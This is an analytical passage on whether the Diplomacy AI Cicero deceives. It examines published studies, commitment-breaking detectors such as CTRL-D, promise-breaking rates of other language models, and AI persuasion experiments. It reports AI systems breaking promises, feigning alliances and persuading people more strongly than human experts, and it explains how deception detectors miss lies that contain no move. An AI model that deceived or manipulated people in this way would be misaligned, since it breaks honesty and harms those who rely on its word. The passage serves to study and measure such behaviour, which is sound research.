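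## How far the results settle the deception claims, 2024 to 2026

The charge that Cicero is an expert liar can mean that it sometimes deceives people, that it deceives more than human players do, or that it wins by deceiving. One clear case is enough to show that Cicero sometimes deceives. Comparing it with human players requires deception rates measured the same way for both. Showing that it wins by deceiving requires testing how well it plays without deception.

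The cases that Park and colleagues selected support the claim that Cicero sometimes deceives, at least if deception doesn't require intent. They can't show that it deceives more than people do, because they include no count of deceptions by either. The rates in the 2024 study allow that comparison, but only for promises about moves.

Neither source gives much evidence on whether Cicero wins by deceiving. Park and colleagues write that repeated deception "helped it win an overwhelming first-place victory" in game 438141, but Cicero might have won that game anyway. In the 24 games of 2024, the detector flagged 130 broken commitments by Cicero, five or six per game, and perhaps half were false alarms. That seems too few to explain 20 wins. But a rate per message counts a trivial broken promise the same as a betrayal that decides the game. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, a member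 of the Cicero team, points out that lying in Diplomacy "has to be done sparingly to be effective", since each lie makes the other player less trusting. A skilled deceiver would therefore have a low rate too.

Messages made no measurable difference in the self-play games, which is some evidence against the idea that Cicero wins by deceiving. But copies of Cicero barely react to messages, so they are also hard to deceive. A better test would be to make Cicero keep its promises in games with humans and measure how often it still won.

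### The four cases under the formula

The 2024 test for broken commitments would not flag most of the episodes that made Cicero notorious, because it checks only whether a promised move is among the sender's orders.

The excuse about a girlfriend mentions no move, so the detector would have nothing to check. Cicero's non-aggression agreement with Russia doesn't name a move either. Cicero had also made that agreement before the attack, and the detector compares a message only with the orders at the end of the same turn. A feigned alliance can therefore last several turns and end in an invasion without the detector finding a broken commitment.

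Cicero's promise to defend England in the North Sea was conditional and named no specific order. The parser might have wrongly converted it into an order, as it did with an Italian player's conditional promise about Serbia, and the detector would then have flagged it for the wrong reason. The episode looks like deception because Cicero's messages to England contrast with its messages to Germany, but the formula never compares messages to different players. If Cicero told Germany that it would attack and then did so, the formula would record a kept promise.

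The detector is most likely to catch the demilitarized zone case. Read literally, its formula doesn't fit a promise to stay out of a province, because no order states where a unit will not go. But the detector did flag a human France who agreed to keep Burgundy clear and then moved in. It would probably have flagged Cicero if Cicero had agreed to keep a named province empty and then entered it that same turn. However, the detector relies on orders, and Park and colleagues report only that Cicero soon proposed an attack on England to Germany.

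So the detector would have correctly flagged at most one of the four cases. Cicero's low rate of broken commitments can't refute accusations that are mostly about other kinds of behaviour.

### Promises that Cicero meant when it made them

Suppose Cicero is playing Germany, plans to move to Sweden and tells England so. A message then arrives from France, the planner forecasts a French attack, and moving to Denmark becomes Cicero's best option. Cicero would have to write to England again to correct the false belief, but Cicero's designers describe no step that checks a new plan against earlier promises and sends corrections.

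The value filter, which keeps Cicero from leaking its attacks, could stop it from telling England that the deal was off. If Cicero's new plan were to attack Norway, that message would give England a chance to defend itself.

Mike Lewis's assurance that Cicero's messages match its current plans could be true even if Cicero broke many promises, because its plans can change after it sends a message. Park and colleagues hold that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and then upheld. Cicero's design does a good deal to make its commitments sincere but little to ensure that it upholds them.

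Whether an unannounced change of plan is deception depends on the definition. Wongkamjan and colleagues count it as deception whatever the motive, though they accept that a broken commitment may be an honest mistake rather than a lie. On the traditional definition of lying, which Park and colleagues discuss in an appendix, a liar says something they believe to be false and intends the listener to believe it. A promise that matched Cicero's plan when it was sent would not be a lie on that definition. Cicero's replanning seems to fit Park and colleagues' own definition of deception, which doesn't require intent, because the victim's false belief results from a procedure that maximises Cicero's score.

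The distinction hardly matters to England, whose support is wasted either way. It matters more for predicting and correcting the behaviour. A program that chose falsehoods for their effect would search for chances to use them. One that only replans could be made more reliable by having it send corrections or give its past promises more weight when it chooses moves.

Later work has tended to repeat the stronger accusation. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Cicero's "premeditated betrayals" as a documented example of strategic deception, citing Park and colleagues. The paper's own definition requires evidence that a system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and selects deceptive outputs for that reason. Cicero pursues a score, and its value filter estimates how messages affect other players. But the published cases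 don't show that it chose any message because the message was misleading.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that settling such cases requires evidence about the process behind an output. Wongkamjan and colleagues had some of this evidence because they logged 2,632 of Cicero's intents, but they used it only to measure persuasion. The log has about one intent for every eight messages Cicero sent, so it may not contain the plan behind each promise.

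Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, propose four levels of safeguards for research on deceptive systems, modelled on the biosafety levels for work with pathogens. The level would depend on what a system could do, regardless of what its makers intended.

### Is Cicero more honest than people?

Across all recipients, the detector flagged 0.64% of Cicero's messages and 1.32% of the humans' messages as broken commitments. About half of these flags are false, but that alone doesn't undermine the comparison. In the sample that experts checked, the detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of messages. If that rate were the same for Cicero and for humans, subtracting it would leave about 0.24% for Cicero and 0.92% for humans, and the human rate would be nearly four times Cicero's instead of about twice.

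The comparison between humans and Cicero fails only if the detector performs differently on their messages, and Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report its accuracy separately for each. If the sample had the same mix of senders as the games and the detector caught real cases equally often for both, false alarms would have to be about four times as common in human messages as in Cicero's to explain the whole gap. That large a difference is possible, because short replies such as "Sure" cause some of the false alarms and humans may write more such replies. Sorting the 39 alarms in the sample by sender would be a simple first check.

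The conditions of the games also matter when interpreting the higher rate of broken commitments among humans. Humans broke promises to each other at least as often as to Cicero, so their readiness to lie to a known bot can't explain the difference. But players who distrusted Cicero may have offered it fewer deals, leaving it with fewer promises to break. It may have made and broken more promises in Meta's league, where opponents didn't know a program was playing. Humans were also losing most of the study's games, and a player whose position is collapsing has more reason to abandon an agreed move and defend.

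Lee writes that humans lied more to Cicero once they recognized it as an AI. The published counts don't show whether the lying increased at that point.

Jonathan May told Lee that Cicero's messages are "things a Diplomacy player has said before" and don't reflect what it is doing. This could be true despite the low rate of broken commitments if few messages contained a promise that the detector could check. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report how many did. The 0.76% rate would mean that Cicero broke about 4% of such promises to humans if one in five of its messages to them contained one, and 38% if only one in fifty did.

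May's remark is still hard to accept when applied to Cicero's statements about its next moves. Cicero writes these from an actual plan, and in Meta's own test they mostly matched that plan. The remark is more plausible for what Cicero says about alliances and long-term intentions, which its planner doesn't control.

### Lies that contain no move

*Should I Trust You?*, by Wongkamjan and colleagues, presents CTRL-D, a detector that looks for proposals that are too good to be true. It uses Cicero's value function, which estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves.

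Let *r* be the move that the recipient of a proposal was planning and *r′* the move that the sender asks for. Let *s′* be the move that the sender promises in return and *s* a move that the sender might make instead. *V* is the estimated value to the recipient and *W* the estimated value to the sender. The detector calculates

*Bait = V(r′, s′) − V(r, s′)*

*Switch = V(r′, s′) − V(r′, s)*

*Edge = W(r′, s) − W(r, s)*

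When England offered to support Germany into Sweden, Germany was planning to enter the North Sea. The bait is what Germany gains by choosing Sweden if England keeps its word. The switch is what Germany loses if it goes to Sweden and England does something else. The edge is what England gains by diverting the German fleet while following its own plan. This gain could be large because the North Sea borders England. A classifier trained on messages from human games combines these three values with the wording of the message.

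The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages between humans, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages and was right about 19, a precision of 0.95, but its recall was only 0.24. Its one false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia, which Germany honoured although it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a general language model, flagged nearly half the messages. Its precision was 0.095, barely better than the 0.08 expected from random flagging.

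Most of the lies that CTRL-D missed contained no proposed move that the parser could find, so calculating the value of moves more accurately wouldn't help detect them. The researchers' crude sorting of human lies by subject also suggests that many lies weren't about moves. They counted any lie containing a word such as "move", "support" or "hold" as one about moves, and more than half of all the lies still ended up in a category called "other".

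Counting lies through moves may also make Cicero in particular look more honest than it is. Its designers tied its messages about the current turn to its planned moves, but they had no similar way to tie its claims of loyalty, excuses or accounts of its feelings to facts. A detector that checks only moves therefore tests the messages that Cicero's design does most to keep truthful, and Cicero could break fewer promises than humans while still making more false statements.

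In their 2025 paper, Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on Meta's collection of games, which includes messages from both Cicero and humans. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and human reviewers who compared the promises with the final orders confirmed about 73% of those flags. But the researchers didn't report separate rates for Cicero and the humans, which would have been a useful check on this dispute.

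### Broken promises by other language models

General language models choose their moves and write their messages without a separate planner like Cicero's. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues built software that lets such models play the full game without special training. They tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games against other language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises, the smallest share, and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, the largest.

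These figures can't be compared directly with Cicero's 0.76%, because they are shares of promises and Cicero's is a share of messages. The methods also differ. Duffy and colleagues used one instance of GPT-4o to find promises and another to decide whether the player's next orders kept them. When a message seemed to contain several promises, they kept only the one to which the first instance gave the highest confidence. The second instance also counted indirect violations and failures to act, which the 2024 formula would often miss. To check reliability, they compared three GPT-4o judges with different settings on 50 messages. The judges agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the GPT-4o judge is moderately consistent with itself, but not that human experts would agree with it.

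Some of the broken promises were probably failures of competence. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep promises that demand little of them and break those that would limit their freedom. But a model can stay neutral by doing nothing, while keeping a promise of support requires a valid support order, which is difficult to write. Models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong, and between 6% and 14% of the orders in the main benchmark were invalid.

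The results also offer little evidence that breaking promises wins games. In the benchmark, Kimi K2 broke far more of its promises than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but their scores were similar, at 40.6 and 39.5, each with a margin of error of about three points.

All four models date from 2025 or earlier. Some evidence about newer ones comes from games much simpler than Diplomacy. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine leading models publicly promise their next action and can then privately choose another. The paper concludes, in its full title, that such models "easily break public promises for self-interest". Because every payoff is known, the researchers can list all the opportunities to break a promise. They also examine the models' written reasoning for signs that a model knew it was deceiving. The 2024 study reported neither a count of opportunities nor the reasoning behind each promise.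 However, the simple games lack the shifting alliances in which Cicero's plans changed.

### Persuasion by newer systems

Other AI systems have out-persuaded human experts, so Cicero's weakness at persuasion is not a general limit of AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems shifted people's attitudes by about 14 percentage points, roughly six points more than either world championship debaters or professional canvassers did. Debaters coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI still trailed it by about four points.

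The advantage also appeared when money was involved. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the AI's advantage to how much information it could supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, and a conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Cicero also wrote much more than its human opponents, but its suggestions succeeded less often. Extra facts may help less in Diplomacy, where everyone can see the board and the main uncertainty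 is what the other player will do.

Players may have resisted Cicero because they knew it was a machine, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. That weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Cicero was also competing against the players.

The participants were poor judges of honesty, as the Diplomacy players had been. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of false claims the partner had made (correlation 0.05). Unlike the Diplomacy players, however, they were not bargaining with an opponent and had no later turn in which to catch the persuader breaking a promise. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested. Their results show that current AI can be highly persuasive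 in conversation, but not how well it would persuade a Diplomacy player who has already been betrayed.
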